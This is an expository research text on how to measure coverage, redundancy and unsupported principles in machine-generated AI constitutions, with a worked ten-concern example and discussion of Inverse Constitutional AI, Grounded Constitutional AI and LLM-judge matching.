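# Measuring Coverage and Redundancy in Machine-Generated Principle Sets

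## What a generated principle set is and what coverage and redundancy mean

A principle set is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for how an AI system should behave, such as "respect the user's privacy" or "keep answers short". Many researchers call such a list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, the training method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. Developers write some of these lists themselves and generate others by having a language model propose rules based on source material, such as survey answers or records of which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A generated list can have flaws that are hard to see by reading it. It may leave out things that people asked for, which is a failure of coverage, or repeat the same rule in different words, which is redundancy.

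In Constitutional AI, a list of principles replaces much of the human labelling. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the original method. A model answers prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful behaviour, criticises its answer against the principles, and writes a better one. Developers then fine-tune a model on these revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model generates pairs of answers. A feedback model compares the answers in each pair using one randomly chosen principle, and its preference becomes the training label for harmlessness.

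Training directly on human preferences leaves the values behind them unstated. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues argue in *Living constitutions* (2026) that people can read, cite and dispute a written constitution. Their proposal for publicly backed national language models requires every statement in a constitution to be traceable to a source that justifies it. When a model condenses thousands of comments into eight lines, there is no guarantee that each line can be traced this way, so somebody has to check the lines against the comments.

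### From preferences to principles

The method that most work on generated principle sets builds on comes from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces judgements. Findeis and colleagues start with judgements and look for principles that would have produced them. Their raw material is pairwise preference data, in which each entry holds two texts and a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. They state the task as a search for the best list *c* of at most *n* principles:

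$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original preferences and $p_M(c)$ for the choices a language model *M* makes when its prompt contains the list *c*. Agreement, usually called reconstruction accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two match.

Nobody can try every possible list, so the algorithm approximates the best one in five steps.

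1. A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes a few rules that might explain the choice. Each rule has ten words or fewer and opens with "Select the response that". The default is two different prompts per pair, one of them slanted towards bad traits, because early trials had shown that a single prompt rarely yields both positive and negative rules.
2. An embedding model turns every candidate rule into an embedding, a list of numberswhose position in space reflects meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. A standard procedure, k-means, then sorts the candidates into *k* groups of neighbours. The user chooses *k*.
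3. The algorithm keeps one randomly chosen rule from each group and drops the others.
4. A language model applies each surviving rule to each pair and votes for the first text, for the second, or for "not applicable". A model in this role is an LLM judge.
5. The algorithm discards rules that do not help to recover the labels, and by default also those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*, which is five in most of the experiments.

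The model processes each pair separately, so it proposes nearly the same rule many times. Steps 2 and 3 are meant to reduce this repetition, as is an optional second round of clustering at the end.

The generated list carries information about the preferences. Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a collection of human choices between model answers, with all the labels reversed so that a model could not score well by relying on its default preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with a generated one. These figures are averages over six runs, each using only 65 pairs to generate the list and 65 others to test it. Without the voting and filtering steps, agreement fell from 66% to 41%.

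Deduplication made much less difference, and it did not always raise agreement. On artificial data built from arbitrary rules such as "prefer cats over dogs", agreement fell from 87% to 80% when the researchers left the duplicates in. On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, it rose from 66% to 70%. With six runs and standard deviations of up to 17 points, neither change is reliable. High reconstruction accuracy is therefore no evidence that a list is free of duplicates. Findeis and colleagues suspect that repetition helps a model follow a principle that conflicts with its biases. They still recommend deduplication in most cases, since shorter lists cost less to run and are easier to read.

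The choice of *k* is a weak point. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, ran the method with 400 candidates per dataset and a fixed *k* of 100, which doesn't change whether the candidates contain thirty different ideas or three hundred. Too many groups leave near-identical rules in the set, while too few put unrelated rules in the same group, where all but one are discarded. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, therefore cluster by a similarity threshold, so the number of groups depends on the data. They also replace the random pick from each group with a language model's summary of the five candidates nearest the group's centre.

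Bell and colleagues' larger objection is that a choice between two texts does not reveal the reason for it. In their example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only that choice would probably propose a rule favouring detail, but the annotator's written explanation was that the shorter answer sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Bell and colleagues therefore generate principles from such explanations, and add general statements of values that people gave in a survey. Findeis and colleagues also concede that quite different lists can reconstruct the same preferences equally well, so a list that predicts choices need not contain the considerations that people had in mind.

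Coverage compares a list of principles with what people said they wanted, so measuring it requires some record of what they said. Reconstruction accuracy instead compares the list with people's choices.

### Coverage in a worked example

Such a record is divided into source items, each of which is one survey answer, one preference with its reason, or one passage of a document. A source item may contain several concerns. A concern is a distinct request or objection, and each occurrence of it is a mention. A match is somebody's judgement that a principle expresses a concern.

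Suppose a company collects comments on its chatbot and finds that they mention ten concerns a total of 100 times. A language model generates eight principles, P1 to P8, from the same comments. These numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Concern | Mentions | Matching principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30 | P1, P2 |
| Politeness | 20 | P3 |
| Brevity | 15 | P4, P5 |
| Privacy | 10 | P6 |
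| Admitting uncertainty | 8 | P7 |
| Refusing dangerous help | 6 | none |
| Fairness | 4 | none |
| No manipulation | 3 | none |
| Disclosing that it is an AI | 2 | none |
| Child safety | 2 | none |

P8 asks for answers in the form of lists. It does not appear in the table because nobody mentioned the matter.

Concern coverage is the share of distinct concerns that at least one principle matches:

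$$\text{concern coverage}=\frac{\text{concerns with at least one match}}{\text{all distinct concerns}}=\frac{5}{10}=50\%$$

Mention-weighted coverage counts each concern as often as people raised it:

$$\text{mention-weighted coverage}=\frac{\text{mentions of matched concerns}}{\text{all mentions}}=\frac{30+20+15+10+8}{100}=83\%$$

The set omits half the concerns, including dangerous help and child safety, but a reader who saw only the 83% would think it nearly complete. The five concerns that the model left out are the ones people raised least often, and a pipeline that favours broadly applicable rules will tend to produce this pattern.

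A low count is also not good evidence that people care little. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons annotators gave for preferring one answer over another with the values that participants in PRISM, a survey and conversation dataset, stated before talking to any of the models. The annotators wrote mostly about directness and correct answers. Fairness, tone and safety came up much more often in the survey. Current models seldom say anything vile in response to everyday prompts, so annotators working with those prompts have little occasion to object to it. The prompts therefore bias mention-weighted coverage.

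Both measures are special cases of one formula, which *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) gives for the testing of AI systems against acceptance criteria:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{a\in A,\ \text{covered}(a)} w(a)}{\sum_{a\in A} w(a)}$$

*A* is the list of things that ought to be covered, and *w(a)* is the weight of item *a*. Equal weights give concern coverage, and weights equal to the number of mentions give mention-weighted coverage. Weights can also reflect the stakes. If the company gave a weight of 3 to dangerous help, manipulation and child safety, and 1 to each of the other seven concerns, the same eight principles would score 5 out of 16, or 31%. Because the weights are a decision about what matters, anyone who publishes a weighted figure should publish the weights with it. The methodology document requires every claim that an item is covered to rest on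 a path that an auditor can follow. Each claim that fails the audit lowers the score by that item's share of the total weight.

All these figures depend on how strict the matching is. *Rubricon* (2026) gives an example of strict matching in its prompt for an LLM judge. The judge assesses rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a model's answer to a task) rather than principles for AI behaviour, but the judgement is of the same kind. The judge receives one requirement and the current rubric, and returns "covered", "partial" or "uncovered". To return "covered", it must cite the specific criterion that would penalise an answer for breaking the requirement. Vague criteria such as "the response is well-organized" do not count. If the requirement is to compare products on both cost and speed but the rubric mentions only cost, the judge returns "partial".

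Evaluators also have to choose how to score partial matches. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), also about rubrics, scores an expert's criterion as 1 if the generated rubric covers it fully and as 0 otherwise. If P7 only requires the chatbot to admit uncertainty on medical questions, this all-or-nothing rule lowers concern coverage to 40% and mention-weighted coverage to 75%, even though the set and the comments haven't changed.

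### Redundant and unsupported principles

Coverage looks from the concerns to the principles. The redundancy rate leaves the concerns aside and compares the principles with one another:

$$\text{redundancy rate}=1-\frac{\text{distinct meanings in the set}}{\text{number of principles}}=1-\frac{6}{8}=25\%$$

P1 and P2 have the same meaning, as do P4 and P5. The other four cover politeness, privacy, uncertainty and list formatting, so the eight principles have six distinct meanings.

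It is hard to decide when two principles have the same meaning. Findeis and colleagues print the lists that their method produced in six runs for a group of PRISM participants. The best run recovered 25 of the group's 30 preferences with five principles. Under these principles, the judge should prefer a response that (1) avoids repetition, (2) is concise and to the point, (3) is concise and directly addresses the user's concern, (4) avoids unrelated information, and (5) gives a direct, concise answer. If principles 2, 3 and 5, which are all about concision, share one meaning, the redundancy rate is 40%. The rate falls to 20% if addressing the user's concern counts as a separate demand, and rises to 80% if all five are read as "do not waste words". Clifford and colleagues list redundancy among the properties of a constitution that are difficult to measure.

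Duplicates lengthen a principle set and can also give the repeated idea unintended extra weight. If a training run picks principles uniformly at random from the example set, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, brevity decides a quarter of the comparisons and politeness an eighth, even though people mentioned politeness more often.

P8 has a different defect. It repeats nothing, but it answers to no concern in the source, which makes it an unsupported principle:

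$$\text{unsupported share}=\frac{\text{principles that match no concern}}{\text{number of principles}}=\frac{1}{8}=12.5\%$$

An editor can usually merge duplicates without losing anything, but needs to check where an unsupported principle came from. The model may have made it up, or may have inferred it from a pattern in people's choices that they never put into words. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule favouring numbered lists on the original AlpacaEval labels. It applied to only 12% of the pairs, but matched people's preferences in 73% of those. A rule like P8 can therefore predict choices fairly well even if no one has ever asked for lists. This doesn't settle whether it belongs in a constitution, since people may reward a format without wanting it as a rule.

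Sometimes a generated criterion has no match because the reference list is incomplete. *From Structure to Validity* counts generated criteria that are valid and relevant but absent from the experts' list, and reports their share as "novelty". A high unsupported share alone does not show which of these explanations is correct.

### Other meanings of the same words

Published figures for coverage and redundancy often measure something other than the quantities defined above. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) generates metrics for AI agents from people's comments on recorded runs, and reports both "coverage" and "redundancy". *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) generates rubrics for legal due-diligence work and reports "recall" against lists that senior practitioners wrote. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, reproduces the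 "coverage score" of ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions. None of the three deals with principles for AI behaviour. The table shows what each work counts and the closest measure above.

| Work | Its term | What the share counts | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | relevance | pairs on which one principle gives a verdict | applicability rate |
| Clifford and colleagues | coverage | pairs on which one principle gives a verdict | applicability rate |
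| Zhu and colleagues | coverage | points in human feedback that have a matching trait | mention-weighted coverage |
| Zhu and colleagues | redundancy | detected traits that match no point in the feedback | leftover principles of any kind |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | recall | items on an expert list that some generated criterion expresses | concern coverage against a reference list |
| *From Structure to Validity* | coverage | expert criteria that the rubric covers in full | concern coverage against a reference list |
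| *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* | coverage | acceptance criteria with a recorded verdict, by weight | none; a failed test counts as covered |
| *Autorubric* | coverage | rubric criteria that one answer meets, by weight | none; a grade for the answer |

The applicability rate is the measure most likely to mislead, because it describes a single principle without reference to a list of concerns. A rule to "choose the better answer" would apply to every pair and express no particular concern. A rule about privacy might apply to few pairs and still be the only one to express a concern that accounts for a tenth of the mentions. If privacy comes up in 4 of 100 test pairs, P6, the privacy rule, has an applicability rate of 4%, and the default filter of Inverse Constitutional AI would remove it. Concern coverage would then drop from 50% to 40%, and mention-weighted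 coverage from 83% to 73%. Findeis and colleagues set the 10% threshold to remove over-specific rules that do not generalise, which is sensible if the aim is to predict most choices with five principles. When a set is meant to represent what people asked for, the same threshold routinely removes rare concerns.

Karkehabadi and colleagues calculate recall in the same way as concern coverage, but the denominator is a reference list that experts or others have drawn up independently of the generated set. This list can include requirements that no source item mentions and omit things that many source items do mention, so a set may score well against the comments and badly against the experts' list, or the reverse. Karkehabadi and colleagues also report precision, the share of generated criteria that match at least one item on the list. If the ten concerns served as the reference list, the example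 set would have a precision of 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. P2 and P5 both count as hits because each matches a concern, so precision detects unsupported principles but not duplicates.

Zhu and colleagues' redundancy measure has the opposite problem, because it counts both principles that repeat another and principles that match no concern, without distinguishing them. In their procedure, an LLM judge rates an agent's run on every metric, and each positive or negative rating is a trait of that run. Another model then looks for the single best matching trait for each point in the human feedback, and traits not matched to any point count as redundant. In the example, if each concern is matched to only one principle, accuracy is matched to P1 and brevity to P4. P2 and P5 are left over because they repeat those principles, and P8 is left over because it matches no concern. The result is three of eight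 principles, or 37.5%, which combines the 25% that repeat another principle with the 12.5% that match no concern.

The redundancy rate and the unsupported share do not always add up to the leftover share. If a ninth principle also asks for lists, it is both a duplicate of P8 and unsupported. The redundancy rate becomes 3 in 9 and the unsupported share 2 in 9, but only 4 of the 9 principles are left over, because the new one is counted in both. An editor who knew only the leftover figure could not tell whether to merge principles or investigate them.

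In Zhu and colleagues' setting, a trait may also go unmatched because each run receives one piece of feedback, which contains one or two points on average. A metric may describe a run correctly, duplicate no other metric and concern something users care about, yet still count towards redundancy because the annotator wrote about something else.

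## Turning the source material into a list of concerns

Concern coverage is a fraction whose denominator is the number of concerns, which is ten in the worked example. Real comments don't come with a list of concerns, so somebody has to decide where one concern ends and the next begins. These decisions can change the score more than a better principle would. Researchers have studied them mainly in fact-checking, requirements engineering and public consultations, where the units are claims, requirements or opinions. Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), a method from Bell and colleagues, is an exception because it breaks up people's statements about how AI should behave.

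### Why choices alone do not fix the concerns

A record of which reply someone preferred is a poor source for the list because it leaves out the reason. In the "flurk in my glooben" example, an analyst who saw only the choice would probably list "detailed answers" as a concern and miss "do not be dismissive". A language model that generates principles from the same choice is likely to make the same mistake. Its rule about detail would then match a concern the annotator never had, and the coverage figure would not show that a rule about tone was missing.

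Bell and colleagues do not claim to recover exactly what the annotators had in mind, even with written reasons. If the source contains only choices, an evaluator can ask some of the same people for their reasons or mark every concern on the list as inferred.

### Splitting items into single concerns

People often raise several concerns at once. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat et al., 2026) uses answers to the Grand Débat National, a nationwide consultation France held in 2019. Five hired annotators with a background in political science divided 1,231 answers into 2,285 units, each on a single topic. One answer contained eleven units. A unit may consist of separate passages, and some text belongs to no unit.

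Where two annotators had divided the same answer into units, Lequeu and colleagues compared the results using F1, which runs from 0 (no units in common) to 1 (all units in common). F1 was between 0.72 and 0.77 when two units counted as the same if they shared at least half their words, and between 0.42 and 0.44 when they had to be identical. The annotators mostly saw the same topics but drew the boundaries in different places. The more lenient figure matters more for a list of concerns, because the number of concerns doesn't depend on exactly which words belong to each one.

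Results from other fields vary. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025), two people split three German administrative documents into single facts, and seven language models split 800. Agreement varied widely even after several rounds of work on the guidelines, particularly over conditions and phrases joined by "and". "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. Three documents are a small sample, and other studies found higher agreement. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators reached 92% agreement on how to split statements from health videos. In *VISTA* (2025), which deals with factual errors in chatbot dialogues, the annotators' lists of claims overlapped with an F1 of 0.86. However, those annotators could edit a shared machine-written draft, which makes agreement easier.

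Annotators can also agree on the number of units but disagree about their content. The annotators in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) found the same number of claims in a sentence 93% of the time. Their agreement on the relation that a claim asserts was only 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For a research paper's statement that one kind of information "complements" another, three annotators recorded three different relations. Similarly, two analysts might each find three concerns in a comment but name them differently.

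The task seems to be easier when coders start with a list of candidates. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a study of how chatbots ask clarifying questions, two people and a language model marked which items on a prepared list a user had disclosed in 50 exchanges. The two people agreed at 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, and the model agreed with them at 0.80 and 0.79. These tasks and measures are too different for a strict comparison, but the results favour working in two passes. People first debate the list of concerns, using part of the material. A model or a second team then marks the mentions of each listed concern in the rest, with a category for anything that does not fit.

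Language models can also do the splitting, but they lose some concerns. Bell and colleagues illustrate their splitting step with a PRISM participant who wanted AI to be friendly and uplifting, to show nothing vile or unethical, to remember past conversations and to "always be respectful". The model returned three principles, none about respect. It may have merged respect with friendliness, although a reply can be respectful without being friendly.

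The prompt for this step is also inconsistent about respect. One of its four worked examples separates being respectful from avoiding offensive language, while another keeps them in a single principle. Such examples can affect the output. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tried two prompts with different instructions but the same worked examples, and got identical lists of claims for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

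*ReqGenX* (2026) found a similar imbalance when language models split old software requirements documents into single statements. For most combinations of model and dataset, fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support in the source, and over 90% passed a test for containing only one requirement. But some of the source content was lost, partly because a revision step removes anything redundant or vague. That is reasonable for software requirements, but a vague remark in a public comment may be the only trace of a concern.

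### Rewriting concerns in a common form

The units produced by splitting differ in style, and some make no sense without the surrounding text. Lequeu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite each unit as a plain statement that anyone can understand without the original answer. They also do this for fairness, because clear writing correlates with socioeconomic status and they want later steps to treat all citizens alike. Rewriting made similar opinions easier to group. The average silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and well separated, rose from 0.46 to 0.59.

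The main danger is that the model adds ideas the citizen did not express. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewrites that their annotators had corrected, and 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions that the citizen had not written. The models made these additions even when the prompt told them not to. If someone asks for short answers and the rewrite adds "so as not to confuse vulnerable users", the list gains a concern that nobody raised, and a generated principle about vulnerable users would then look well supported. A small model trained on the corrected rewrites made such additions in 2% of its outputs, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. Its most common fault was oversimplification.

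Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, set out four requirements for the output of a splitting step in fact-checking, and all four also apply to splitting source material into concerns. Each statement should make at most one assertion, and no two should be near-paraphrases. Together, the statements should cover the original and include every person, date and number in it. *CREDENCE* also flags statements that cannot be understood alone. "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" fails until the program replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein". For comments about AI, the statements should preserve conditions and exceptions as carefully as names and dates. "No medical advice" is a different concern from "no medical advice unless I ask for it", and Schmidt and colleagues saw language models leave out conditions, among other things.

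Rewriting also helps check whether comments have been split far enough. The guidelines in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) asked annotators to restate each part of an argument as one simple statement. If they couldn't, the part might need further splitting. Some comments are hard to restate because they are ambiguous. "It should be careful about health" might be a request for accuracy, for privacy or for a referral to a doctor. Claimify, a tool for fact-checking introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies passages that have several plausible readings when the context does not settle which is right. An evaluator can likewise put such comments in a separate "unclear" category instead of choosing a reading.

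### How fine the distinctions should be

A concern has no natural size. *Google Summer of Code* (2019) surveyed participants in a programme that introduces students to open-source software. It sorted their open-ended answers into 481 codes, the codes into 17 concepts, and the concepts into 7 categories. Any of the three numbers could serve as the denominator of a coverage figure.

The ten-concern example shows why the list of concerns matters. The table below changes only that list and keeps the eight principles and the comments the same.

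| List of concerns | Concerns | Matched | Concern coverage | Mention-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
| Politeness becomes courtesy, patience and no condescension; P3 matches all three | 12 | 7 | 58% | 83% |
| Accuracy becomes correct facts (18 mentions), current information (7) and citing sources (5); P1 and P2 match only the first | 12 | 5 | 42% | 71% |
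| Dangerous help, manipulation and child safety become "safety" | 8 | 5 | 63% | 83% |
| Fairness and politeness become "respectful treatment"; P3 matches it | 9 | 5 | 56% | 87% |

Merging concerns can substantially raise or lower concern coverage. Coverage rises to 83% (5 out of 6) if the analyst puts all five unmatched concerns under one heading, and falls to 17% (1 out of 6) if the analyst does this with the five matched concerns instead. Mention-weighted coverage stays at 83% in both cases because the mentions move with their concerns. It changes only when a merger joins a matched concern to an unmatched one, or when a split uncovers a part that no principle addresses. The last row of the table is the most worrying because both figures rise while the gap on fairness is no longer visible.

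The same effect occurs in fact-checking. Wanner and colleagues applied several splitting methods to the same machine-written biographies. Depending on the method, the average biography contained between 20 and 42 claims that the text supported, and the factual precision score also changed.

Splitting as finely as possible doesn't work, because very small pieces lose the context that gives them meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), also on fact-checking, says neither extreme is ideal. *PACE* (2026) gives a usable rule in a prompt that turns text into knowledge base entries: split only where the source makes distinct claims that someone could store or retrieve independently, and keep details together if they belong to the same assertion. For principles, the rule could be to separate two concerns if a chatbot could respect one while violating the other. A chatbot can be polite while giving worse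 advice to one group of users, so politeness and fairness are separate concerns. It can also refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still be unsafe for children, so "safety" is too broad to be a single concern.

This rule leaves room for judgement, and the evaluator applying it may want a high score. To limit bias, the evaluator can finalize the list before anyone sees the generated principles. The evaluator can also keep two levels, such as "safety" and its three parts, and report coverage for both. A large difference between the levels means that the set includes broad headings but covers few of their parts, or that some of its principles are narrower than the headings they match.

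### Whether to weight by frequency

Mention-weighted coverage is less sensitive to splitting, but it depends on how people count mentions. The *Google Summer of Code* survey reported the number of participants behind each theme but cautioned that these numbers show how much evidence there is for a theme, not necessarily how important it is. The same caution applies to the 30 mentions of accuracy in the example.

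One decision is whether to count mentions or people. If 12 people made those 30 mentions and each person counted only once, the total would fall from 100 to 82, and mention-weighted coverage from 83% to 79% (65 out of 82). Another decision is how to treat identical submissions, which may be copies of a campaign letter or technical errors. Lequeu and colleagues removed duplicates from the French consultation, along with answers shorter than 30 characters or longer than 600, which reduced 355,000 contributions to 240,000. These steps are sensible for building a dataset, but each changes the weights in a coverage figure, and the upper length limit also removes the people who had most to say.

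Unweighted coverage is not neutral either, because it counts a passing remark as much as a demand that hundreds of people made. It is safest to publish both weighted and unweighted coverage, along with the unmatched concerns and their counts, so that readers can decide how much two mentions of child safety should count.

### Having people check a sample

A human check has to compare the list with the source to find invented concerns, and the source with the list to find omitted ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a small check of this kind, in which two of its authors compared 410 claims with the 15 model-written texts from which a language model had extracted them. All but one were faithful to the text, 13 needed extra context to make sense, and the lists omitted three claims. Public comments are messier than a language model's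 factual prose, so nobody should assume a similar result for them without checking.

Random samples are good at revealing common errors and poor at revealing rare omissions. Suppose the 100 mentions in the example came from 100 separate comments, two of which were about child safety. A random sample of 20 comments would contain neither of them 64% of the time:

$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{79}{99}\approx 0.64$$

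If the splitting model had overlooked both, the checkers would probably never have found out. They can catch more omissions by also reading the comments for which the model returned nothing, or much less than the length would suggest. Software can help find these comments. *DecMetrics* (2025), which deals with factual claims, recombines the pieces of a split text and has a model estimate whether they cover the original. A low estimate for "always be respectful" and the other pieces of the same comment would have sent that comment to a human reader.

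### What the source itself leaves out

The list can contain only what the source contains, however carefully people draw it up. GCAI draws on two sources. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and wrote down their reasons. In the PRISM survey, participants said which principles AI should follow whatever the task. Bell and colleagues searched both sources for keywords on six themes and counted, for each theme, the records that contained at least one of its keywords.

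| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Safety came up about four times as often in PRISM as in HelpSteer2, and fairness about 16 times as often. The comparison is rough, partly because HelpSteer2 annotators were explaining a single choice while PRISM participants were describing everything they wanted, which gave every theme more chance to come up. That difference cannot explain the whole pattern, because directness was more common in HelpSteer2. The keywords are also imprecise. "Privacy" and "harmful" count towards ethics rather than safety, and "kind" counts towards tone even in "any kind of question".

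GCAI fills half of its list from each source. After grouping similar candidates and summarising the groups, it scores the principles from HelpSteer2 by how well they predict the annotators' choices:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{comparisons to which the principle is relevant}+9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that applied to three comparisons and predicted all of them correctly would score 3 out of 12, or 25%, whereas one that applied to 300 and predicted 200 correctly would score 200 out of 309, or 65%. A rare concern is therefore unlikely to enter the list through HelpSteer2. The PRISM statements have no choices to predict, so GCAI ranks groups of them by how similar their members are.

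Bell and colleagues limited the list to ten principles, which was bound to leave gaps. They quote a PRISM participant who named user privacy among the most important principles, but none of the ten mentions privacy. The list does include acting without bias and not giving anyone false or harmful information. For comparison, they ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the HelpSteer2 choices without the written reasons. This produced ten principles about helpful, well-presented answers, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", and none about harm or fairness.

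They then surveyed 101 people in the United States. Of the 51 who compared the two whole lists, 41 preferred GCAI's for their own use and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the country, about 80% in each case. On moral grounding, 43 chose GCAI's list and two chose the other. The published win rates of 74% for coherence and 71% for acceptability to a diverse community leave out ties. If ties are counted, only about half the participants favoured GCAI's list on either measure. People gave factuality as their reason most often. According to Bell and colleagues, all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI's list, although their table of themes records only 48 such mentions. People who preferred the other list mostly wanted direct answers or found it easier to read.

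The remaining 50 participants rated six principles each, three from each list, without seeing either list as a whole. The difference nearly disappeared. Agreement with the principles averaged 4.4 out of 5 for GCAI and 4.6 for the comparison list, a difference within the margin of error. Of seven quality ratings, Bell and colleagues report a significant difference only on fairness, where the comparison list did better. They conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but coverage is a simpler explanation. Few people object to "Directly answer the user's specific request" when they see it alone, and they can notice that fairness is missing only when they see the whole list, so ratings of single principles cannot detect what a list leaves out.

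The lists also made a difference in training. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B once with each list and tested both versions on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI version's answers and 37% of the other version's. The GCAI version steered the user towards something less harmful in 75% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other version. The two versions scored nearly the same on a general knowledge test (62.4% and 62.1%) and on a test of social bias, so the principle about acting without bias had no visible effect on the bias test. The training and test prompts came from the same collection. With only one model trained per list, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

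None of this isolates the value of written reasons. GCAI had two sources and the comparison method had one, so the survey statements from PRISM may account for most of the advantage. Running GCAI on the HelpSteer2 reasons alone would help separate the effect of the reasons from that of the survey statements. The comparison list is also repetitive, with two principles on structure and several on detail, and participants may have disliked the repetition.

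The choice of source matters for measuring coverage whichever explanation is right. A set could match every concern in the HelpSteer2 reasons, giving a concern coverage of 100%, and still omit serious concerns that no annotator had occasion to raise. An evaluator can find such gaps only by going outside the source. They could ask people in general terms what they would worry about, as PRISM did, or have experts add rare and serious concerns to the list and mark them as additions.

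## Matching principles to concerns and calculating coverage

Once the list of concerns is final, an evaluator decides which principles express which concerns. Eight principles and ten concerns make 80 pairs, which one person can judge in an afternoon. Several hundred candidate principles would make thousands of pairs, so researchers usually use an LLM judge instead. Most of the evidence on how well LLM judging works comes from grading rubrics, metrics for AI agents and checks on reworded questions, so it applies to principles for AI behaviour only by analogy.

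### The matching table

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. An embedding model turns every concern and every principle into an embedding, and a program shortlists the few principles closest to each concern.
2. An LLM judge reads each shortlisted pair and decides whether the principle expresses the concern.
3. The evaluator records the decisions in a table with one row per concern and one column per principle.
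4. The rows with at least one match give the coverage, and the columns without any match give the unsupported principles.

This is the table for the worked example, with a dot for each match.

| Concern | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| Politeness | | | ● | | | | | |
| Brevity | | | | ● | ● | | | |
| Privacy | | | | | | ● | | |
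| Admitting uncertainty | | | | | | | ● | |
| Refusing dangerous help | | | | | | | | |
| Fairness | | | | | | | | |
| No manipulation | | | | | | | | |
| Disclosing that it is an AI | | | | | | | | |
| Child safety | | | | | | | | |

The five rows with a dot give the 50% concern coverage calculated earlier, and the empty column shows that P8 is unsupported. Readers can check these results by looking up the pair that each dot represents.

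A quicker method is to have a judge compare two whole lists. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), the judge reads two rubrics and scores recall and precision from 0 to 10 each. The judge can recognize when several criteria jointly cover a concern, which a table of pairs can miss. If one principle requires correct facts and another requires recent ones, neither alone covers "correct, current information". But a recall score of 6 doesn't show which concerns are missing. An evaluator can keep the table and still catch joint coverage by showing the judge all the partial matches for a concern together.

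Shortlisting saves work but can miss matches. When Zhu and colleagues clustered embeddings of comments on AI agents, the clusters mostly reflected the agents' tasks rather than their behaviour. Similarly, a principle about admitting doubt in medical answers might lie closer to concerns about health than to the concern about uncertainty. A final set seldom has more than a few dozen principles, so the evaluator can check every unmatched concern against the whole set.

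*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) counts two criteria as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.7, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. It deliberately avoids an LLM judge. Comparing embeddings takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but a similarity threshold may well treat "no medical advice" and "no medical advice unless I ask for it" as the same requirement because they share most of their words.

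Another option is to pair each principle with at most one concern. *Position* (2025), which deals with themes in clinical transcripts, proposes this but acknowledges that one machine-generated theme may correspond to several human ones. The restriction is too severe for measuring coverage, because a principle like "Treat every user with equal courtesy" expresses both politeness and fairness but would get credit for only one.

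### Why each direction needs its own question

Karkehabadi and colleagues needed shortlists because their candidate pools were large. One legal due-diligence task had 478 generated criteria and 58 expert criteria, or 27,724 possible pairs. To measure recall, they retrieved the six generated criteria nearest to each expert criterion, and the judge decided whether any of the six stated the same requirement. Two criteria matched only if they concerned the same issue and the same entity or provision, and called for the same action, such as flagging or quantifying something.

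To measure precision, they start again from the generated criteria and retrieve the six nearest expert criteria for each one. They then give the judge a different prompt, about whether the generated criterion is useful. They reuse a decision from the recall stage only if it established a match. The two sets of shortlists contain at most 3,216 pairs, about 12% of the total.

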